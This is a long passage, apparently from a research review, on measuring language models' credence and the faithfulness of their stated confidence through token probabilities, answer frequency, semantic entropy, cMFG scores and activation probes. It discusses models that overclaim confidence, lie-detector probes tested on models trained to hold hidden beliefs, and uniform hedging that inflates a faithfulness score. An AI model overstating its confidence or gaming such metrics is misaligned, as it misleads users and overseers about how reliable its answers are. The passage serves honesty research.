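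According to Wagner and Abend, the probability of a reply equals the probability of the event when the speaker's estimate is correct and the speaker chooses replies in proportion to that estimate. Of these conditions, measuring credence requires only the second, since a credence may be wrong. But training that rewards right answers works against the second condition. Wagner and Abend therefore attribute much of the overconfidence that researchers find in the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models to a "category error" by the researchers.

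Wagner and Abend criticise a 2024 study by Yona and others that tested faithfulness by comparing how decisive a model's answers sound with how likely the model is to generate them. In their example, two models are asked when Mark Bils was born. One replies "March 22, 1958", and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. Both may always give that date because neither has a better candidate, so a high probability of generating the date doesn't make the hedge unfaithful.

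They propose having the model state probabilities explicitly. That suits their purpose, which is to estimate the probabilities of events, but in a test of honesty it cannot replace the measure they argue against, because the stated probability is what the researcher wants to check.

P(True) avoids the problem of many wordings, but their objection still applies to it. A model that aimed only at judging answers correctly would put all its probability on "True" whenever its credence exceeded 0.5. In practice P(True) often takes intermediate values, and how informative they are varies with the model and the questions. Phalod compared P(True) with the length-normalized likelihood on two sets of multiple-choice questions. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.89 on science questions, compared with 0.56 for the likelihood. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about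 popular misconceptions, the improvement was only from 0.59 to 0.67. With the small model TinyLlama, P(True) did worse than chance on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.36 compared with 0.56 for the likelihood. A low AUROC on misconceptions need not count against a credence measure. It is more worrying that, for another small model, rewording the request to check the same answers changed the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

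### How post-training changes the probabilities

The objection from Wagner and Abend is weaker for base models, because pretraining doesn't reward a model for always giving its best guess. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, a loss that depends on how much probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer to a certain kind of question, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the top answer would reduce the loss, so training should teach the model to do so if the adjustment is simple enough to learn.

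Reinforcement learning instead rewards whole replies, and a model can maximise its reward by always giving the reply that earns the most. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that training on example answers restored good calibration in a small Qwen3 model whose earlier training had ended with reinforcement learning.

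*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the calibration of six base models with that of their instruction-tuned versions, using the probabilities of lettered options on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The expected calibration error averaged 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. The tuned models' average rose to 0.22 when the questions were in the chat format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the model.

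Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an early model trained by reinforcement learning. But this adjustment fits the probabilities to how often the model's answers are correct, so the adjusted probabilities can't serve as its credences.

Poorer calibration doesn't by itself show that token probabilities match the models' credences less closely after tuning, since the tuned models might really have become surer of their answers. But a second experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They gave tuned models a question and a possible answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked whether the answer was correct. P(True) averaged 15.8 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, with differences of 7 to 31 points across the six models, even though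 the proposition was the same. A model might reasonably treat having given an answer as evidence for it, but then P(True) measures its credence after answering, which may be higher than the credence that led it to answer.

### The same answer under different prompts

The text before an answer can change its token score even more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested each of five open instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions covering trivia, science, popular misconceptions and exam subjects. Each model wrote a short guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the stated probability and the label recording whether the guess was correct fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they computed the guess's token score. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as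 the score.

The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the guess. A model that stated 80% on average would seem to overclaim by 65 points in the first case and by 7 in the second. It seems very unlikely that the models' credences in their answers differed that much between the two prompts.

Kim and Kang also compared the calibration of the stated confidence and the token score. They measured the gap between them as the expected calibration error of the stated confidence minus that of the token score. With the bare question, the gap's average size was 0.304. Using the prompt that produced the answer instead changed the gap by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself, and reversed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. Yet the token score's average calibration error hardly changed (0.309 against 0.308).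 The scores had been below the models' accuracy in 18 combinations and were now above it in all 20, so overconfidence had replaced underconfidence.

Rescaling the scores would not remove the difference, because the prompt also changed how they ranked the answers. The AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 with the bare question to 0.757 with the other prompt, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. On average, the token score was therefore a worse guide than stated confidence to which answers were right with the bare question, but a better one with the other prompt.

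Most of the change came from the instruction. When Kim and Kang told the model to give only a short guess, instead of asking the question alone, the mean score rose from 0.185 to 0.562. This is probably because a chat model usually answers a plain question in a sentence, so it is unlikely to begin with a bare name, whatever its credence in the answer. Requesting a probability had a smaller effect, raising the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732. This complicates a test of honesty, because asking a model for its confidence changed the figure against which a researcher would judge its reply.

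The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, where the average shift in the gap was between 0.306 and 0.359. In base models it was 0.140. When the models saw lettered options and replied with a letter, the shift was at most 0.057 for four of the five original models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it was 0.343 on the science questions and 0.148 on the exam questions. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

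They also set out an alignment rule, which requires the stated confidence, the token score and the correctness label to refer to the same answer to the same question. Scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer breaks this rule. When Kim and Kang did this on purpose, under the prompt that had produced the models' answers, the mean token score fell from 0.732 to 0.273 and the gap changed by 0.224. But the AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783, so the mistake can look like an improvement. Scoring the reference answer lets information about the truth into the measure, because the reference often matches the model's answer when that answer is right.

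A test of faithfulness doesn't need correctness labels, but the stated confidence and the score must concern the same answer, preferably in the same words. When Kim and Kang supplied correct answers to the trivia questions, the models' stated confidence was 11 points higher for the dataset's main form of the answer than for the first accepted alternative. Scoring the same answer is necessary but not sufficient, since the scores of 0.149 and 0.732 both meet that requirement.

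### What to fix and disclose

Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral, and that researchers should measure the score under the same prompt they will use it with. For a test of honesty, that means measuring it in the conversation where the model states its confidence.

If the model reasons first, the researcher also has to choose where in the text to measure the answer's probability. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer as the open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned through mathematics problems. The probability was mostly close to either its level without reasoning or its final level, and in most cases a single sentence moved it from one to the other. After that sentence, the token probability mainly measures whether the answer follows from what the model has already written. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found an extreme case in which a model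 that handles images and text gave its next answer a probability of almost 1 once an earlier answer and its reasoning were in the conversation.

One remedy is to repeat the reasoning many times and average the probability the model gives an option at the point where it commits to an answer. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that this average equals the long-run share of runs in which the model chooses that option, provided that it samples at a temperature of 1 from its full vocabulary. This holds because the model draws its choice in each run from those same probabilities. In their experiment, which simulated shoppers' responses to prices, averaging probabilities needed up to 20 times less computation than counting choices. Sun and Zhang call the average "model belief" but take no position on whether models have beliefs. Because the average estimates answer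 frequency, any doubts about answer frequency as a measure of credence also apply to the average.

A report that uses token probabilities should state at least the following:

| Choice | What to disclose | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Base or instruction-tuned, and whether in the chat format | Average calibration error of 0.06 for base models, 0.22 for tuned models in the chat format (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) |
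| Scoring prompt | The full text, and where the answer begins | Mean score of 0.149 or 0.732 (Kim and Kang) |
| Scored answer | The exact words, and whether the model produced them | Mean score of 0.732 for the model's answer, 0.273 for the reference (Kim and Kang) |
| Formula | How token probabilities combine, and which tokens count | 0.72 to 0.90 in the Fight Club example |
| Source of the answer, for P(True) | Whether it appears as the model's or the user's | 15.8 points on average (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) |
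| Position | Before, during or after any reasoning | Close to 1 once the text implies the answer (*The Cost of Reasoning*) |

The researcher should also disclose how much probability falls outside the counted tokens. Companies that sell access to their models may reveal only part of the distribution. Toney-Wails and Wails, for example, could see only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

Token probability is easiest to defend as a measure of credence when a base model answers from a complete list of options, each with a one-token label, without reasoning first. The question should have one right answer, and the probabilities should hardly change when the researcher rewords the question or reorders the options. For an instruction-tuned model, the researcher also needs evidence that the probabilities reflect credence and not just the choice of a reply.

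Questions about chance can supply some of that evidence. A researcher can tell the model that someone has tossed a fair coin, rolled a fair die and drawn a card out of sight, and then measure P(True) for "the coin landed heads", "the die shows a 4" and "the card is not a heart". A model that can state the odds presumably has credences of about 0.50, 0.17 and 0.75. If P(True) is close to 0 or 1 instead, it isn't measuring credence on these questions, and the researcher has little reason to trust its level on others. Passing the test would rule out this most obvious failure without fitting anything to correct answers, but it would not prove that P(True) measures credence on questions of fact. If P(True) fails the test, it might still rank the model's answers by credence under one fixed prompt. The researcher could then check whether stated confidence follows the same order, but not by how many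 points the model overclaims.

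## Counting how often the model gives the same answer

A model's answer frequency is the share of its replies to a repeated question that give the same answer. Researchers can measure it even when the model's developer hides the token probabilities, and it is the usual measure of credence in research on faithfulness.

### From samples to a frequency

The researcher asks the model the same question n times in separate conversations, so that no reply can influence another. A person or a second model then groups the replies that mean the same thing. If k of the n replies give the same answer, its answer frequency is k / n.

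Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. It replies "St. Louis" four times, "It was Saint Louis, Missouri" three times, "Chicago" twice and "Paris" once. Grouping the replies by city gives frequencies of 0.7 for St. Louis, 0.2 for Chicago and 0.1 for Paris. Without the grouping, the most common reply would have a frequency of only 0.4.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and others introduced in 2023, summarises the whole spread of answers in one number:

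H = −Σ fₘ ln fₘ, over all meanings m

Here fₘ is the frequency of meaning m. The entropy is 0 if all n replies mean the same thing and ln n if they all differ in meaning. In the Olympics example it is 0.80, compared with 2.30 for ten different answers. Researchers mostly use it to find questions that a model is likely to get wrong. According to Yona and colleagues, a 2024 study found that it had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

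Frequency is more useful than semantic entropy for testing honesty, because a question has the same semantic entropy whichever answer the model gives. If the model replies "Chicago", the entropy is still 0.80, although the frequency of that answer is only 0.2. The entropy can also change while the frequency of the main answer stays at 0.7. It would rise to 0.94 if three cities shared the remaining 0.3 equally.

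### Sampling error and temperature

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the draws are independent and the model gives an answer at true rate p, the standard error of the frequency measured over n samples is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a true rate of 0.7 and ten samples, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.145. The researcher will count five or fewer replies of "St. Louis" about 15% of the time, and nine or ten about 15% of the time. The standard error falls to 0.10 with 20 samples and 0.046 with 100. A model that states 90% when its true rate is 70% overclaims by 20 points, which is only 1.4 standard errors with ten samples.

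Unanimous replies are easy to overinterpret, because the formula gives a standard error of zero when the measured frequency is 1. But a model with a true rate of 0.9 will give the same answer in all ten of ten replies 35% of the time.

Sampling error also makes honest models look less faithful. If a model has a 70% chance of giving a particular answer and always states 70% confidence in it, the frequency measured from ten samples will differ from the stated confidence by an average of 11 points. With 20 samples, the average gap is 8 points.

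Errors in comparing the replies add to this. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, GPT-5 judged whether pairs of replies contradicted each other and was right 92% of the time. If its error rate was the same for contradictory and consistent pairs, a model that never contradicted itself would be measured as consistent 92% of the time.

The standard error formula assumes independent draws, but not every study uses them. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) generated 20 comparison responses per question with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations instead of drawing at random. The share of these responses that give a particular answer may not match how often the model would give it in ordinary use.

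Temperature has a larger effect than most of these errors, and taking more samples doesn't remove it. If the true rates in the Olympics example are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, they change as follows:

| Temperature | St. Louis | Chicago | Paris | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
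| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

On these figures, a model that states 80% would underclaim by 11 percentage points at a temperature of 0.5 and overclaim by 28 at a temperature of 2. The figures hold exactly if a single draw decides the answer. In longer replies the temperature affects every token, so the effect is harder to predict. Keeling and Street favour a temperature of 1, which at least gives researchers a common setting.

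### When frequency and belief come apart

A model can repeat an answer it doubts, as in Wagner and Abend's birth date example. It can also repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to the answer's content. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, had GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini answer 48 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, each with four lettered options. The models answered every question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

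If a model chooses C because it believes the answer printed there, it should still choose that answer when the options are reordered and its letter changes. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. Both models also chose D about 15% of the time, rather than the expected 25%, whichever answer was there. Researchers who use lettered options should therefore shuffle them between samples and count answers by content, so that a preference for a letter shows up as disagreement between samples.

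A model's answers can also vary when it has no doubt. Asked for a French city, it might say "Lyon" only one time in five, even though it is certain that Lyon is one. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* avoids this problem by measuring confidence in an assertion as the share of replies that do not contradict it. Replies such as "Paris" do not contradict the claim that Lyon is a French city, so the measured confidence in that claim is 1. However, a reply such as "I'm not sure" also contradicts nothing, so it counts in favour of every answer.

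Liu and colleagues ask a judge model whether each sampled response supports the assertion. They count "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "not applicable" as one half. If 12 of 20 responses support an assertion, 4 contradict it and 4 avoid the question, the confidence is 0.70. It would be 0.60 if the evasive responses counted as 0, and 0.80 if they counted as 1.

### The objection that consistent answers are often wrong

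The frequency of an answer estimates the chance that the model will produce it, not the chance that it is right. *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated sampling to estimate a model's chance of being right, but it does so by comparing the samples with a reference answer, which provides information that agreement among the samples cannot.

Ding measured how often models repeatedly give the same wrong answer. In the main experiment, 53 participants from a graduate course each ran models on a share of the questions, taking 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. In 77% of GPT-4.1's runs on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. On 28% of the questions, the model was consistently wrong for every participant who tried them. A smaller check found the same problem in newer models. Claude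 Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and its answer was wrong on 36% of those.

These results are a good reason not to trust an answer just because a model repeats it. They are much weaker evidence against using answer frequency to measure credence, because a model that firmly believes a misconception should repeat it. Yona and colleagues make this argument, taking "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, whether or not that answer is right.

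That answers the complaint about correctness, but it does not justify calling the frequency a credence, because a model need not choose its answers in proportion to its credences. Yona and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a model's intrinsic uncertainty as its chance of giving conflicting answers. But a user who reads "I'm 90% sure it was St. Louis" takes it as a claim about the Olympics, not as a forecast of the model's next reply. If the stated confidence doesn't match the answer frequency, the model has misdescribed its own behaviour. To call the statement dishonest, a researcher also needs evidence that the frequency reflects the model's beliefs on questions of that kind.

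### Scoring the wording against the frequency

Most of this research compares answer frequency with the wording of a reply and not with a stated percentage. The standard score, which Yona and others proposed in 2024, is faithful response uncertainty. For a response R that makes N assertions, it is:

F(R) = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|

Here conf(Aₙ) is the model's confidence in assertion Aₙ, which the researcher measures by sampling, and dec(Aₙ) is how decisive the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues give the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes two assertions. Suppose the claim that he is an American politician has a decisiveness of 1, and "possibly" lowers the decisiveness of the claim about his birth year to 0.5. If the model has a confidence of 1 in the first claim, because it never contradicts it, and 0.9 in the second, the gaps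 between confidence and decisiveness are 0 and 0.4, and the response scores 1 − (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.80.

A judge model usually rates how decisive an answer sounds, and a poor prompt for the judge can make the score inaccurate. Liu and colleagues compared ratings from the 2024 scoring method and from their own method with how decisive people found the same hedging phrases. The rank correlation with human judgment was 0.06 for the 2024 method and 0.64 for theirs.

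To score a whole dataset, researchers sort the responses into ten groups by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average F within each group, and average the ten results. The final average is the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG).

A cMFG of 1 means a perfect match. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* gives 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence, but that is true only at the extremes of the scale. With responses spread evenly through all ten groups, several uninformative ways of hedging do better:

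| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.50 |
| A random point on the scale each time | 0.67 |
| Always "there is a 50% chance" | 0.75 |

The last figure follows because a confidence between 0 and 1 is on average 0.25 away from 0.5. A model can therefore raise its score from 0.50 to 0.75 by attaching the same hedge to everything it says. The cMFG alone does not show whether the model's hedges varied with its confidence.

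### How faithful models are

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded fully certain even when their sampled answers differed. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Averages far below 0.50 are lower than a model that always sounds certain should get, and may partly reflect how the calculation treats groups with no responses.

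Those models, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* covers 13 mostly newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and allows each model to mean something different by the same hedging phrase. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it gives 90% of the time, which would mislead people but still be consistent. The study therefore averages the confidence of the sentences in which a model uses each phrase.

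The averages for different phrases were close together, even though confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. Their standard deviation within a dataset was 8% of their mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% for GPT-5 and at most 29% for any model. For a mean confidence of 0.80, 8% is about 6 points. Most models kept their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but largely because their confidence tended to be lower in sentences they hedged than in those they didn't. Their choice of hedge conveyed little about how confident they were. Leaving out the unhedged sentences lowered the rank correlation between datasets from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

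Models that write out long reasoning need a different procedure, because two runs may not contain comparable steps. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* keeps the reasoning up to a given step, has the model continue from there ten times, and counts the continuations consistent with the original step. It repeats this for up to 20 steps in each piece of reasoning. On this measure, a small DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 0.66 and QwQ-32B 0.67. The rank correlation between how decisive a step sounded and how consistently the model reproduced it was only 0.16.

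Those averages come from a modified cMFG that covers only the range of confidence the model uses, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. The modification gives uninformative hedging an even higher score. If a model's confidence ranges evenly from 0.5 to 1, it scores 0.75 by always expressing full certainty. Reasoning also makes the problem of acceptable variation worse. A model that could solve an equation by factoring or by substitution may choose differently each time without doubting either method.

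The same study compared two instruction-tuned models with versions trained further on examples of reasoning. For these comparisons, it measured confidence from token probabilities and activations, not by sampling. After the extra training, the Llama model wrote more hesitantly on graduate-level science questions, with its average decisiveness falling from 0.80 to 0.46, but its confidence stayed about the same or rose slightly. Its faithfulness fell on both measures.

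### Prompts that ask for faithful hedging

Liu and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness through prompting alone. In their method, MetaFaith, one language model writes instructions for another. The most effective instructions describe the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning a good sense of its own uncertainty, and include examples of hedging language. Across models, this raised the average cMFG by up to 0.24 compared with simply asking the model to express uncertainty, with little loss of accuracy. Annotators preferred the resulting responses in 83% of comparisons.

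To find out whether the description of metacognition mattered, Liu and colleagues removed it and kept the examples of hedging. These are the scores on PopQA, a set of difficult trivia questions, with instructions that GPT-4o wrote:

| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
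| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The examples alone produced about half to four-fifths of the improvement. Adding the description improved the score for every model, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is crucial. But no score exceeds 0.75, which a model could get by always stating 50% confidence. Much of the gain could therefore have come from more hedging, whether or not the hedges matched the model's confidence.

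The study of hedging phrases gives a reason to suspect this. When the analysis was repeated on four models with a metacognitive prompt, the phrases became harder to tell apart by confidence in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation between phrases fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. The prompts also failed to carry over to reasoning models, where they improved accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged.

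### Training reports to match the frequency

Fine-tuning has worked better. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trains a model on its own answers, with hedges added to match its confidence. The researchers drew ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured the model's confidence in each answer as the share of the others that did not contradict it. The hedges ranged from "impossible" for a confidence of up to 0.1, through "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, to "certain" above 0.90. The researchers did not use the correct answers, so the method cannot adjust the hedges to reflect whether the model's answers are true.

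Training raised the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's cMFG on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 for a prompt requesting uncertainty. On two question sets not used in training, it was 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The spread of answers hardly changed, which matters because a model could also become more faithful by changing its answers to suit its hedges.

The model's score of 0.78 is barely above what it would get by always saying "50%", but its hedges varied. It called 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible", 20% "almost impossible" and 2% "certain", with the rest in between. These hedges sound odd, since a person would rarely offer an answer and call it impossible. But if the model had assigned the same mixture of hedges at random, it would have scored only about 0.63, so the training did make the hedges follow the answer frequency.

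Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had less success with the small model Gemma 3 4B. Cacioli pre-registered the experiment, publishing the plan before collecting the data. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and Cacioli converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence between 5% and 95%. As planned, Cacioli trained the model only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, so that it would not learn wrong answers. After training, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57% to 50%. Nearly all the remaining questions had high targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating high confidence.

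Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, whereas a control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501. The model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, and its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. Accuracy again fell by more than 7 points, and the result comes from one training run of one small model.

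Cacioli counted how many samples were correct, which requires the answer key. The title suggests self-consistency, which normally means agreement among samples. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its answer frequency was 100%, but its training target was 5%. The experiment therefore taught the model to predict its accuracy, as Han and colleagues also do. When the model firmly holds a misconception, this training pushes its stated confidence away from its credence.

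### Access to a belief or imitation of a statistic

The researchers fine-tuned the OLMo model to predict how often it would repeat an answer, and scored its predictions against that same frequency. Its success shows that a model can learn to predict this frequency, but not how it does so. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, without sensing its own state. Rare names probably coincide with inconsistent answers in all three sets of trivia questions, so good results on new questions do not rule this out.

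The model's stated confidence sometimes differs between answers to the same question, which is hard to explain by a rule about questions alone. Asked who directed *Anything Else*, it called Woody Allen "very likely" in one sample and an obscure name "almost impossible" in another. But it could still be judging how plausible a name looks next to a film title, which another model could do equally well. Yona and colleagues mention comparing models as one way to address this. If a second model, trained on the same examples, predicts the first model's answer frequencies just as accurately, the first model's reports are not evidence that it has special access to its own state.

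A more direct test would be to take a model trained to hedge faithfully and teach it some obscure facts from ordinary documents until it answers questions about them consistently. If its hedges depend on its current state, it should hedge less on those facts and remain doubtful about equally obscure ones it was not taught. A model that only reacts to rare names would hedge on both alike. Passing this test would show that the hedges depend on something that also governs the answers. It would not show whether that something is a credence or only a readiness to give a particular answer, because both should change when the model learns the fact.

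## Reading credence from internal activations with linear probes

Token probabilities and answer frequencies both describe what a model is likely to write, so its habits of wording or choice can distort them. A linear probe instead estimates credence from the network's activations. If training has taught a model to overstate its confidence, its activations might still encode its lower credence. But what a probe finds depends heavily on what the researcher trains it to predict.

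### Building a probe

The researcher first chooses a layer and a position in the text. Each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the activations at the first word of a question contain nothing about the rest. Most researchers therefore use the last token of the question, or a token just after the answer if they want to measure credence in it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for one token at one layer are a list of 4,096 numbers.

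The researcher then runs the model on many questions, saves this list for each one and pairs it with a label. If the label is yes or no, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, w·h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 1.5 and 0.8, and b is −0.4. Then w·h is 1.4, and p is 1 / (1 + e^−1.0), or about 0.73. If the label is a number, researchers often use ridge regression, which fits w·h + b to the label and penalises large weights. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the output depends only on how far the activations lie along it.

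A linear model with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 questions, even a random one, so it has to be tested on new questions. Researchers must also keep those test questions out of every earlier step. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's program would work before the model had written any of it, and computed even the scaling of the activations from the training questions alone. Researchers must also choose the layer without using the test questions, because the layer that scores best on them out of 30 will look better than it is.

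More flexible probes can find more than linear ones, but Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, prefer a linear probe because a flexible one might succeed by learning complicated boundaries that match no single direction in the network.

### The label decides what the probe measures

Suppose a model thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Over 50 samples it answers "Sydney" 48 times and "Canberra" twice, and it states 90% confidence in "Sydney". A researcher could pair the same activations with any of three labels:

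| Label | Value | What a successful probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that are correct | 0.04 | How often the model is right |
| Share of samples that give the main answer | 0.96 | How often the model repeats itself |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | What the model will state |

If the researcher took each probe's output as the model's credence in "Sydney", the stated 90% would look greatly exaggerated under the first label, slightly understated under the second and perfectly honest under the third.

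Training a probe on correctness fits it to the truth instead of the model's credence, which is what the probe is meant to measure. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong, so his nephew learns to reverse them. The nephew's forecasts are then accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's views, but the uncle believes the opposite. A probe can likewise use any regularity in the activations to predict accurately, whether or not the model draws the same conclusion from it.

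Levinstein and Herrmann also cite Harding's (2023) condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Training a probe on correctness works against this, because if the probe output the model's high credence in "Sydney", training would correct that output as an error.

A probe can be trained to predict a model's self-consistency without an answer key. Kossen and others introduced a version in 2024 that predicts semantic entropy. Once trained, such a probe requires only a single pass through the network instead of repeated sampling. However, it estimates how varied the model's answers would be, so every doubt about answer frequency as a measure of credence also applies to it.

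A probe trained on stated confidence has the opposite problem. If the researcher takes its output as credence, the average measured reporting error will be about zero however much the model overclaims. Such a probe is still useful for finding where the network stores the confidence it is going to state.

### Probing for truth without labels

In 2022 Collin Burns and others proposed a way to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), gives a probe pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains it to minimise this loss:

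L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and p⁻ is its output for the negation. The first term favors outputs that add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The probe's accuracy was often above 80%, slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. This raised the hope that researchers could find out what a model takes to be true even when its answer is different.

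Even a successful CCS probe would not measure credence, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out. Outputs of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation have a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs to the extremes, whatever the model's credence is. At best the probe shows which of the two statements the model believes.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and a supervised method on LLaMA 30B. The supervised method, from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), trains small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. These probes scored over 80% on common facts but failed on negated sentences. Their accuracy on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", was at first 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. After Levinstein and Herrmann added the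 original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

The CCS probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At two of the three layers that Levinstein and Herrmann describe in detail, the average output was at least 0.97 for affirmative statements and at most 0.04 for negated ones. Those probes were detecting negation, which satisfies the formula almost perfectly because the two outputs add up to about 1 and neither is near 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann had rescaled the activations to prevent this, as Burns and others had done, but the rescaling failed. They accept that better rescaling might hide the grammatical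 difference, but coherence alone would still not distinguish truth from other properties.

LLaMA 30B is an old model, and probes have improved since. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the models' written reasoning confirmed. The detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and this was partly because Cooney's method of confirming beliefs favoured those that appeared in the reasoning. Models that overclaim usually do so because of their training, not because a prompt tells them to, so this result matters for stated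 confidence.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) applies probes directly to confidence. Miao and Ungar studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) on four sets of questions. In separate prompts, they asked a model only to solve a problem, only to say how confident it was that it could solve it, or to do both.

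The accuracy label for each question was the share of correct answers across 50 attempts by the model. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, position along the resulting direction had a correlation of 0.80 with binned accuracy. Without binning, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions, and a probe for stated confidence explained up to 85%.

They then compared the directions of the two probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations encode when it is likely to be wrong but its stated confidence does not reflect this, which they call a readout failure. Cacioli favours the same explanation for small models whose stated confidence predicts correctness at near-chance levels, while probes on the same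 questions reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

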